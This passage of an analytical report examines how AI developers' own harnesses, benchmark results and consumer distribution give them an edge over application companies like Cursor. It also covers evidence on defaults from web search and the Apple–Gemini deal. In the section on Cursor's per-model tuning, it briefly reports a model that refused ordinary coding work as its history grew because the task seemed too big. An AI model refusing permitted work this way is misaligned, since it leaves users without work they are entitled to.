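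A harness can also work poorly with other companies' models. *kw-bench* (2026), a study of agents on office tasks, found that Claude Code returned PDF pages as images, which suits Claude but filled the history when the harness ran another company's model. In that test, the outside model couldn't call Codex's special patch and search tools because of the format they used.

### A better harness, a tuned harness and a trained model

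Three different things can make a developer's own product score higher, and only one of them requires training the model.

A developer's harness may be better for any model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed a harness so that it shortened old tool results as space for the agent's history ran out and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. When that space was very small, the same model solved 72 of 169 problems, up from 43. Three other models also improved with the changed harness, which Lewis had not adjusted for them.

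A company can also tune a harness to a particular model without changing the model. The system in *Reinforcement Building* (2026) did this automatically for agents that repair security flaws. A harness tuned for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered another model's success rate by 12 points. The same harness raised the success rate of Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points, but a harness tuned for Gemma raised it by 32.2. Each harness took only a few hundred practice runs to build.

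Cursor does this kind of tuning by hand. It gives each model the editing format that model was trained on, and writes separate prompts for each developer's models and even for different versions of the same model. Heule and Katz describe OpenAI's models as more literal and Claude as more tolerant of imprecise instructions. One model began to refuse work as its history filled up, apparently because the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced the problem by changing the prompt.

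Only the developer can train Claude or GPT to suit a harness, because training changes the model's parameters, and an application company that buys access through an API doesn't have them. The company can still write a better harness or tune one. If Claude scored higher in Claude Code than in Cursor, Anthropic would therefore have an advantage Cursor couldn't match only to the extent that the difference came from training.

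### The two-by-two test

A researcher can measure how well two developers' models fit their own harnesses by running each model in both harnesses. The scores here are invented.

| | A's harness | B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 |
| Model B | 60 | 66 |

Model A scores 8 points higher in its own harness than in model B's, and model B scores 6 points higher in its own than in model A's, for an average advantage of 7 points.

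Averaging the two home advantages cancels out differences in the general quality of the harnesses. Suppose A's developer improves its harness in a way that adds 5 points to any model's score, so the scores in that harness rise to 75 and 65. Model A's home advantage grows to 13 points and model B's falls to 1, but the average is still 7. If A's developer published only its own model's scores, readers might credit all 13 points to a special fit between model and harness, although 5 would come from a change that helps every model.

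The test doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of training, since either could produce the 7 points. To separate them, the researcher also needs a version of the model from before it was trained in the harness. Suppose an earlier version of model A scored 58 in A's original harness and 55 in B's. Training then added 12 points in A's harness and 7 in B's, so 5 points of the gain are specific to A's harness. The other 3 points of model A's advantage in its original harness existed before the training.

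Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading models, because developers don't usually release the earlier versions. Outsiders can run the two-by-two test, but most published comparisons lack at least one of its four scores.

### What the benchmarks show

The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the model and the harness separately. In July 2026, it included six models that the organisers had tested on version 2.1 of the benchmark in both the model developer's own harness and Terminus 2, a neutral harness made by Terminal-Bench.

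| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

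Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so any one of the smaller differences could be due to chance. But all three Claude models did better in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, and chance is less likely to explain all three results together. Google's models got no such benefit from Google's harness. Nobody ran GPT in Claude Code or Claude in Codex for this leaderboard, so we can't tell whether Claude Code suits Claude especially well or is just better than Terminus 2 in general.

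Li and colleagues used more outside harnesses and found less of an advantage. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks, each in its developer's own harness and in four harnesses from other organisations. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 points and 1.1 points. On the third, Terminal-Bench 4, it solved 31 of 63 tasks in Claude Code and 36 in OpenHands. For GPT-6 Astra, the best outside harness beat Codex by 2 to 5 points on every benchmark.

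They counted only one run of each task, so these small differences could also be due to chance. Another of their results is probably too large to be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude beat GPT by 36 tasks to 31 in OpenHands, but GPT beat Claude by 38 to 19 in Pi. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes either harness, so a model can fit a harness well even if its developer didn't train it in that harness. Pi gives a model few tools and no default time limit on commands, and GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limit.

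Liu and Han ran the same model in the same harness more than once to account for chance. On 45 hard SWE-bench problems, a repeat run typically changed the outcome of 13% of them. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 problems in three runs in Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other problems, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code and about 93% in each of the other two. Claude Code's lead on these problems was not statistically significant, and Liu and Han estimate that its true size is between 0 and 4 percentage points.

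Claude Code had no lead on the 45 hard problems, where there was more room for improvement than on the easier ones, 93% of which the model solved in other harnesses. It also cost more, averaging 42 cents per problem compared with 39 cents in the other two harnesses.

In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents doing office work, models completed more tasks in their developers' own harnesses than in OpenClaw: GPT-5.4 completed 29 percentage points more in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17 points more in Claude Code. When the agents were given written guidance on the applications and on how to approach the work, those leads fell to 6 points and 1 point. Most of OpenClaw's disadvantage therefore came from missing instructions, which anyone could write, and at most a small part came from training.

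Harnesses differ more in cost than in how many tasks they help a model solve. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks, using two models. With the same model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4 in Pi than in DeepSeek's harness, and cost $4.66 per task instead of $19.94. A developer that reduced token use this much in its own product would save a lot of computing power. But Pi is an outside harness, so an application company could achieve the same saving.

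### The ARC-AGI-3 results

The choice of setup mattered much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

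ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. Suppose the model works out on its tenth move that a key opens only blue doors. In the standard harness, it may have to discover this again later if it didn't write it down.

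An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard harness at a cost of $26,000 and 99.9% on the adapted one at $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol after enabling one setting that preserves reasoning and another that turns on compaction.

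These results show that a harness can greatly affect how well even one of the strongest models performs. They don't show how much OpenAI gained by training its models for a harness, because the same trained model ran in both setups. Any model would probably do worse if it lost its earlier reasoning. OpenAI has trained some models to work through compaction, which may have increased the gain, but measuring that would require testing a version of the model without that training.

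Claude Fable 5.2 appears to have benefited too. It scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), and ARC Prize lists it at 97.72%, presumably in a setup adapted for Anthropic's models. Its gain of about 19 points is smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra's 30, but both models finished so close to the maximum that the difference is weak evidence of which one fits its setup better.

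OpenAI also sells both features through its API, so an application company can use them in its own harness. But the API returns compacted history in encrypted form, and presumably only OpenAI's models can use it. This is a problem for companies like Cursor, whose customers can switch between developers' models. To switch a long task to Claude, Cursor would have to give Claude the full history or a separate summary, which might leave out something important.

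### How long the advantage lasts

A developer with a popular product can keep improving the fit between its model and harness by watching how people use the product. Cursor, for example, measures how much of an agent's code is still in the customer's project after a set time. It also has a language model judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. A programmer who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error message probably isn't. Cursor uses these signals to compare versions of its harness, and a developer could also turn them into scores for reinforcement learning.

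Suppose an agent's fix for a date bug passes the tests, but the programmer deletes it an hour later because it slows the program. A developer that sells only API access sees the requests and perhaps the test result. A developer that also makes the editor can see that the programmer deleted the fix. It can then use similar cases to train its next model, which may attract more users and give the developer more cases to train on.

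Several things weaken this loop. The developers promise not to train on business customers' content by default, and those customers include many of the heaviest users of coding agents. People also keep bad code because they haven't noticed the problem, so keeping code is an unreliable sign that it's good. And an application company can run much the same loop on its harness with its own customers' data. OpenAI describes such a loop for an agent that prepares tax returns. It combines corrections from tax practitioners, records of the agent's work and repeated improvements made with Codex. Outsiders don't know how much usage data has improved the Claude or GPT models themselves.

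Competitors can copy a harness fairly easily. OpenAI publishes Codex's code and advises API customers to start from its prompt and use its exact patch tool, because OpenAI trained the model on that format. InfoQ (2026) notes that the Codex harness can also run other companies' models if they support the same interface. Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source closed, but the program has to send its prompts and tool definitions to a model, and Thangarajah and colleagues recorded all of that traffic with a public tool.

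Copying and tuning still take time. Heule and Katz say that Cursor spends weeks on each new model when it gets early access. Suppose three developers each release four models a year and each model takes three weeks to tune. Cursor would have 36 weeks of tuning to do a year, while each developer would have 12. A developer that denied Cursor early access would also gain a few weeks in which its own product fit the new model better. In a fast-moving market, that lead may matter more than the small differences that remain after Cursor finishes tuning.

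Stronger models may need less fitting to a harness. When Cursor built its agent in late 2024, it limited how many tools the model could use in one turn and enlarged file reads that were too small. It has since removed most of these controls. Liu and Han took away Claude Code's file-editing tools, and Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard problems changed by no more than one problem. The Terminal-Bench scores also suggest that harness fit matters less for newer models. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* shows GPT-5.4 at 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2, a gap of 22.5 points, while the official leaderboard shows a gap of 5.2 points for its successor, GPT-5.5. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a strong model can still depend heavily on its setup.

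Developers also have a reason to limit how much better a model works in their own harness than in others. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to many companies that have their own harnesses, and a model that worked well only in Claude Code or Codex would be less useful to those companies. The makers of KAT-Coder trained it in several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, to keep it from working well in only one. This method doesn't always achieve much. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on runs from four harnesses and estimated an average gain of less than one point in those harnesses. It found no clear gain in a fifth harness that the model hadn't trained in. But the model solved fewer than one problem in ten, so the result may not apply to much stronger models.

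Companies can also train models for harnesses they didn't make. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), Du, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained an open-weight model inside Claude Code, OpenHands and OpenCode. Its SWE-bench Verified score rose by 6 to 9 points in each harness. An application company could do the same in its own harness, and could change the harness as the model learns, as *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) proposes.

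Cursor has already moved toward training a model for its own harness by developing Grok 4.5 with SpaceX. According to Snorkel AI, the model scored 79.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Cursor's command-line harness in July 2026, about four points behind Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Snorkel lists no score for Grok 4.5 in another harness, so we don't know how much its fit with Cursor contributed to the result.

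## How much is distribution through a consumer assistant worth?

The developer of a popular chat assistant can offer each new product to people who already use the assistant and may already pay for it. An application company has to find its customers some other way. This distribution advantage could easily outweigh the few benchmark points that a developer gains by training a model for its own harness. But Anthropic has built a large business although far fewer people use its assistant than use ChatGPT, so distribution must be worth more for some products than for others.

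### The size of the audience

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). At the previous year's conference, it had announced more than 800 million for ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, confirmed the milestone in October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

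| Date | OpenAI, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | over 800 million | 650 million |
| Early 2026 | over 900 million | 750 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | over 1 billion |

Weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable. If 40 of 100 people use an assistant every day and the other 60 open it once a month, it has 100 monthly users but only about 54 in a typical week. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is larger than the table shows, because ChatGPT's count is weekly and Gemini's is monthly. Early in 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app.

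The audiences for ChatGPT and Gemini both grew by about half in a year. Google could promote Gemini in its Android phone system, its Chrome browser and its leading search engine. OpenAI had no comparable distribution when it launched ChatGPT, but it still has the larger audience. Being early with a product that people wanted evidently mattered more than Google's existing reach.

### What access to existing users is worth

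If OpenAI persuaded 1% of its 1.2 billion users to buy a new plan for $20 a month, it would gain 12 million customers and $2.88 billion a year in revenue. An application company selling the same thing might spend $100 on advertising and sales to win each customer, or $1.2 billion for 12 million, while OpenAI can add a button to a program that these people already open every week.

The $2.88 billion overstates what the audience is worth because it is revenue, before costs are subtracted. If computing power and support cost $8 a month for each subscriber, the margin is $12 a month, or $1.73 billion a year across all subscribers. Some customers would also have found the product without the button. If a third would have, the audience accounts for the other 8 million, whose margin is $1.15 billion a year.

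A conversion rate of 1% may be too low or too high. OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers early in 2026, about 5.6% of its weekly users, but they were paying for ChatGPT itself, which they already knew. Many of the users who don't subscribe live in countries where $20 a month is a lot of money. The rate also depends on how many people could use the product. There are only a few tens of millions of professional programmers in the world, so 12 million customers would be a large share of the market for a coding agent but a small share of the market for an office assistant.

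### Bundling Codex with ChatGPT

A developer can also include the new product in a subscription that people already have. For example, a programmer might pay $20 a month for ChatGPT because she likes the chat assistant. The plan includes Codex, which she values at $15 a month. An independent coding program that costs $20 a month would then have to be worth $35 to her before she would buy it, instead of $20 without the bundle. The independent company can therefore lose the sale even if its program is better than Codex.

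OpenAI tightened this bundle on July 9, 2026, by moving Codex, previously a separate program, into a new version of ChatGPT for Windows and Mac, according to iMasters' *ChatGPT Work funde o Codex ao ChatGPT e reorganiza o desktop* (2026). The same day it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that runs on Codex's engine. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, called the result OpenAI's "long-awaited super app."

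The number of people using these agents then rose very quickly. The figures for February and mid-July come from a Chinese news report, 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. The later figures come from Hall's *OpenAI launches small business program* (2026) and IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on OpenAI's September conference.

| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted |
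|---|---|---|
| February | under 1 million | Codex |
| Early June | 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| July 21 | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| End of September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

We can't credit all of this growth to the bundle. OpenAI released a better model, GPT-5.6, on the day it combined the programs. It also reset users' limits and kept a five-hour cap switched off. The July figures include ChatGPT Work, which didn't exist in June. Codex had already grown more than fivefold between February and June, when it was a separate program, though paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it then too. To isolate the bundle's effect, OpenAI would have had to give the combined program to a random half of its users and compare them with the rest.

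The 35 million users are about 3% of OpenAI's weekly total. The share who came to the agents from ChatGPT must be lower, since some programmers started with Codex. In July, when about 1% of OpenAI's users used the agents, 鲍 argued in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* that this small share left plenty of room to convert more people. The small share could also have meant that most ChatGPT users had no use for an agent. It has since nearly tripled, which favours 鲍's reading, but about 97% of OpenAI's users still don't use either product in a given week.

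The surge also strained OpenAI's systems. Traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours, and engineers had to make the models run more efficiently to serve everyone. A developer with little spare computing power may be unable to take full advantage of its audience. Rivals can also respond on price. Within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, 董 reported.

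### Defaults and habit in web search

A default is the product people get if they don't choose one, such as the search engine that comes with a new browser. The best evidence on what defaults are worth comes from web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension until two months after the experiment began. At the start, 96% of them used Google for most searches. The researchers randomly assigned people to several groups, and the table shows what happened to the Google users.

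| What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 58% accepted, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among those was still 46% after two months |

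Only 1.2% of people left Google when the researchers did most of the work of switching for them, so the nuisance of changing a setting was not the only reason people stayed. Trying Bing made a much bigger difference. About 19% of everyone offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks later chose it without further payment. Two-thirds of the people who actively decided to keep it said it was better than they had expected.

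Inattention also mattered. Among those who kept using Bing after the two-day switch, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten or were too lazy to change back. People can therefore stay with a default even when they would rather use something else, or because they haven't discovered that they would like the alternative.

Allcott and colleagues then used the results to estimate how much of Google's lead depends on these effects. If everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and judged both products correctly, Bing's share of the US desktop market would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, because most people prefer it. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points but leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many would keep using a search engine they liked less.

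Google's spending suggests that defaults are valuable. It pays $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices, according to court findings that Allcott and colleagues cite. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had used such agreements to maintain an illegal monopoly. In its decision on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) said the agreements covered the most efficient ways to reach users, kept rivals from getting the searches and data they needed to improve, and discouraged others from investing, which effectively "froze" the market.

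The court refused to require choice screens, which ask users to pick a search engine when they set up a device, because nobody had shown that they increase competition. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues is consistent with that decision, since only 1.2% of Google users switched when asked to choose. Their results give less support to the court's order that Google share some of its search data with competitors. They estimated that access to all of Google's data would raise the rate at which people click on Bing's results only from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they described this estimate as more speculative than their other findings.

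### How far the search evidence applies to assistants

The finding that applies best here is that getting people to try a product is valuable. Few office workers would look for a coding agent, but some will try Codex if it appears in a program they already use, and some of those will keep using it. An application company can do the same with free credits or a trial, but it has to attract people's attention first.

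Getting people to try an assistant should matter less when they already know several, as many people seem to. The Yipit data imply that at least about 40% of the companies it tracks were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic. Simon Willison subscribes to both Claude Code and Codex and can switch between them for every task, so a default has little influence on users like him.

Quality probably matters more for assistants than for search. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's search results, people noticed the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. The true fall could also have been as large as 9 points. A slightly worse list of links wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a coding agent that breaks a program can waste an afternoon. Programmers therefore have good reason to look for the best agent, even if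 they were given a different one.

In other respects, the search experiment may understate the value of distribution through an assistant. Changing search engines is free, and Allcott and colleagues found that the effort of switching hardly mattered. But someone who leaves an assistant may lose a paid subscription and a year of stored conversations. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and the researchers thought switching could be harder on phones, where many people use assistants.

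The court tried to keep Google from repeating its search strategy with AI. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app, require phone makers to install the app as a condition of getting the Play Store, or tie its payments to keeping the app on a device for more than a year. It may still pay for placement, so it could pay a phone maker to install Gemini on every new phone, but it couldn't stop that company from installing ChatGPT too.

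These rules took final form on December 5, 2025 and last six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Both sides have appealed. Government lawyers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

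### Stored memory and connected accounts

An assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user, which makes it harder to leave. Suppose a bakery owner has used ChatGPT for a year, and it has a record of her suppliers, her prices and how she likes to word her letters. She may also have connected it to her other accounts. ChatGPT can work with Slack, Microsoft Teams and Google Drive, according to CHIP Online's *ChatGPT artık sizin yerinize çalışacak* (2026). If setting up another assistant would take her three hours and she values her time at $40 an hour, the new one has to be worth $120 more to her than ChatGPT. Spread over a year, that is $10 a month, or half the price of a typical subscription.

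The same information helps the developer sell other products to her. If OpenAI offers her an agent that orders flour, the agent can start with the information ChatGPT already has about her suppliers, while an outside company's agent would have to ask her for it.

But she can make leaving easier. She can ask ChatGPT to write out what it knows about her and paste the answer into a competing assistant. The answer fits on two pages, so ChatGPT's memory won't keep her from switching for long. Her files are still in Google Drive, and she can let the new assistant read them there.

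Agents with continuing duties may be harder to replace. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's conference, reports that the company introduced Dots, personal agents that run continuously, in September 2026. It also describes specialist versions for accounting, marketing and legal work that a company can set up for its staff. An agent that has chased a company's unpaid invoices for six months has learned which customers pay late and which reminders work. Much of that knowledge is in the agent's records, and the company may not be able to summarise it for a replacement. Dots are too new for us to know how many customers they will help OpenAI keep.

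### Apps inside the assistant

OpenAI has let outside companies put their apps in ChatGPT since 2025. 赛博禅心 reported that in September 2026 OpenAI allowed them to build complete applications there, and changed how companies submit applications and how users find them. Application companies can reach a huge audience this way, but OpenAI decides what that audience sees.

For example, a user might ask ChatGPT to design a poster. ChatGPT could make the poster itself, open one design company's app, or offer a choice of several. If 5 million people make such a request each month and ChatGPT sends 2% of them to one company, that company gets 100,000 visitors a month. OpenAI can reduce that number to almost nothing by improving ChatGPT's own posters or recommending another company, without changing the first company's access to OpenAI's models.

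*An engine not a camera* (2024) rearranged Google's results in an online experiment and found that swapping the first result with the second or third significantly affected which links people clicked. Order probably matters even more in an assistant, which may recommend only one app where a search page lists ten links. But users who already have a favourite app will often ask for it by name.

OpenAI has reasons to treat outside apps well, because good ones make ChatGPT more useful, as good games do for a console. It has also offered application companies two other ways to reach its customers. "Sign in with ChatGPT" lets people use their ChatGPT plan's allowance inside 16 partners' products. A new marketplace lets businesses that have committed to spend a certain amount with OpenAI put some of it towards software from 32 partners.

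Letting users sign in with ChatGPT could relieve a partner of the margin squeeze. Suppose a coding program charges $10 a month and each user consumes tokens that would cost $30 at API prices. The company loses $20 a month on each user if it buys the tokens, but keeps the $10 if users draw on their own ChatGPT plans. Anthropic's rules forbid other companies from using its subscribers' plans this way.

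In return, the partner becomes dependent on OpenAI in a new way. OpenAI keeps the customer's subscription, and if it ended the scheme, the partner would have to start buying tokens or persuade its users to pay much more. OpenAI can presumably also see how much of their allowance its subscribers use in each partner's product, and could use this to identify products worth copying.

### From personal use to business sales

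Employees often bring a tool to work before their employer buys it. An accountant who uses ChatGPT at home might try it on a spreadsheet at the office, show three colleagues, and ask the firm to pay. The firm might then buy 50 seats without ever hearing from the developer's sales staff. OpenAI described this pattern early in 2026, writing that teams start with individual productivity. It had more than 9 million paying business users at the time.

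Codex also spread beyond programmers. About 20% of its 5 million weekly users in June were knowledge workers, such as people who prepare reports and contracts, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. IT之家 reported that 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products by September.

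A developer can, however, win many business customers with a much smaller consumer audience than its rivals have. The research firm eMarketer forecast that 30% of US internet users would use ChatGPT each week in 2026, 21.8% would use Gemini, and only 5.4% would use Claude. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in data from Ramp, a company that handles businesses' cards and bills. Ramp's data covers only its own customers' payments, so it doesn't settle which developer leads overall.

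One reason is that the people who matter most to business sales are a small part of the public. If most programmers tried Claude Code, Claude's share of all internet users would barely change, but those programmers could persuade thousands of employers to pay for the tool. An employee who brings a tool to work needs to know that it does the job well, regardless of how many people use it at home.

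Businesses also buy through other channels. Anthropic gets nearly half of its revenue through cloud companies, which give it plenty of distribution to corporate buyers. Google has its own channel to these buyers, and sold more than 8 million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise within four months of launch, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*.

Business customers provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue early in 2026, and the company expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. Some of those businesses probably came to OpenAI because their staff used ChatGPT, but others wanted its API and would have bought it anyway. We can't tell from the total how many were in each group.

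GitHub Copilot is a clearer case of distribution failing to protect a product. Microsoft owns GitHub, where many programmers store their code, and Visual Studio Code, one of the most popular code editors. It also has contracts with most large companies. Copilot went on general sale in 2022, before Cursor or Claude Code existed. By the start of 2026, each had roughly matched Copilot's market share.

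Copilot may have gained customers even as its share fell, because the market grew so fast, and it might have done worse without Microsoft's help. But Cursor and Claude Code won share even though Cursor's users had to install a new editor and many of Claude Code's users had to get used to typing commands. Programmers can compare two agents on the same bug within an hour, and Microsoft's advantages weren't enough to keep those who found one that worked better.

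A consumer assistant is therefore likely to help a developer most with products that many ordinary users could try and that aren't obviously worse than the alternatives. An agent that sorts email or books travel is a good example. The assistant is likely to help less with coding software, because the buyers are few, easy to reach in other ways and quick to notice a difference in quality.

### Google's models in Apple's assistant

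Apple makes the iPhone, which gives it distribution that even ChatGPT lacks. On January 12, 2026, it agreed to base the next generation of its AI models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In a joint statement (Google, 2026), the companies described a multi-year arrangement and promised a more personalised version of Siri, Apple's assistant, that year. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, the servers it uses for requests too large for a phone.

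Apple and Google didn't disclose what Apple pays for Gemini, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. Earlier reports put the figure at around $1 billion, and a person familiar with the deal said it was not exclusive, according to TechBriefly (2026). Apple had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could have bought from either instead.

The money is minor for Google, whose revenue was $119.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The endorsement may be worth more, since Apple called Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models. Campus Technology's *Apple and Google Strike AI Deal to Bring Gemini Models to Siri* (2026) described the deal as a "high-profile distribution win on the iPhone" for Google.

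That is true of Google's models but not of its assistant. An iPhone owner who asks Siri a question gets used to Siri, and Apple keeps whatever Siri remembers. Because the models run on Apple's devices and servers, Google probably sees few or none of the requests. Google gets a fee for its technology, but the new users are Apple's, and Google can't offer them its next product through Siri unless Apple agrees.

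Supplying Apple also improves Siri, which competes with the Gemini app on iPhones. But Apple could have improved Siri with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models instead, so the deal costs Google only the income from users who would otherwise have stayed with Gemini. Suppose, with invented figures, that Apple pays $1 billion a year, Google earns a margin of $10 a year on each Gemini user, and a better Siri draws 150 million people away from the app. If 120 million of them would have left anyway, the deal accounts for only $300 million of the $1.5 billion Google loses, and Google comes out $700 million ahead by accepting it. Refusing would also have given one of its main competitors the fee and Apple's endorsement.

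A longer-term risk is that Apple replaces Google. If the deal isn't exclusive, Apple can try other suppliers during the deal and keep developing its own models. Most users wouldn't know the model behind Siri had changed. An application company that depends on Claude often has customers who ask for Claude by name, which gives Anthropic some power over that company. Google has little of that power over Apple because Apple's customers ask for Siri.

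Apple's position is strong because it controls what an assistant can do on the iPhone. Siri comes with the phone, and the owner can call it by voice or by holding a button. ChatGPT and Gemini are apps that the owner has to install and usually open, and Apple decides how far they can read messages or act inside other apps. These permissions become more valuable as assistants start to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Google has similar control over Android but shares some of it with phone makers.

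The payments between these companies give a rough idea of what such control is worth. Google pays Apple and other partners $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default. Apple reportedly pays $1 billion for one of the best AI models. Even if that covers only one year, Google pays 26 times as much for access to users. This comparison overstates the value of distribution, because search advertising is unusually profitable and Apple receives only part of the $26 billion. But the gap is so large that the company with the device clearly has the better bargaining position.

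OpenAI has no phone or operating system, so it depends on Apple, Google and Microsoft to let ChatGPT onto people's devices. According to a July report, it plans to start selling a smart speaker in 2027, although a lawsuit from Apple could delay it. A speaker would give OpenAI one device where it chooses the default assistant, but most of its users will still open ChatGPT on a phone or computer that runs a competitor's software.

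## What protects an application company whose supplier competes with it?

Few application companies have as much power over a supplier as Apple has over Google, because most don't control a phone or operating system. They can still protect themselves, for example by buying from several developers or training their own model. The law protects them very little in the United States and somewhat more in Europe.

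### Offering several models

An application company's cheapest defence is to sell more than one developer's models. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would cut Cursor off, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. According to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), Cursor could absorb the loss, though a similar loss might do far more damage to a smaller company. But the 5% figure may understate the risk, because a programmer who uses Claude all day and GPT only for the hardest bugs might leave Cursor if GPT disappeared, and Cursor would then lose the Claude traffic too.

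The main drawback of buying from several developers is the work of adapting the harness to each new model. A company that splits its purchases among three developers may also get a smaller volume discount from each. This protection fails if all the developers refuse to sell, or if customers insist on one model. Windsurf offered other models when Anthropic cut it off in 2025, but some of its users left anyway.

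A company with several models can also route tasks, automatically choosing a model for each one. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per job and a small one costs 10 cents. If 70 of 100 jobs are simple enough for the small model, routing cuts the bill from $100 to $37. If the small model fails on 10 of them and the strong model has to redo the work, the bill rises to $47 and some customers have to wait.

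Routing works less well in the middle of a long job. Processing 200,000 tokens of history with Claude Opus 5.5 costs 4 cents if that history is already stored for the model, but 80 cents if the router switches to it halfway through, because nothing has been stored for it yet.

An application company can also let customers use their own API keys. It then stops paying for their tokens, and they can keep using the model even if the company's contract with the developer ends. But the company loses any mark-up, and the developer gains a direct relationship with people who might buy its own product. Some of the application's features may also not work with a customer's key, as in Cursor.

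This defence works only if the developer accepts keys used in a rival's harness. OpenAI had a reason to accept them from Cursor's users because, as IDC pointed out, separate keys could help it see who was using its models and enforce its terms.

Popular AI advised programmers to treat models as replaceable and to keep their project instructions, prompts and tests in ordinary files that any coding agent can read. Programmers who do this can cope with losing a model, but they can also move more easily from Cursor to Claude Code, so the advice protects them better than it protects Cursor.

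### Open-weight models and training one's own

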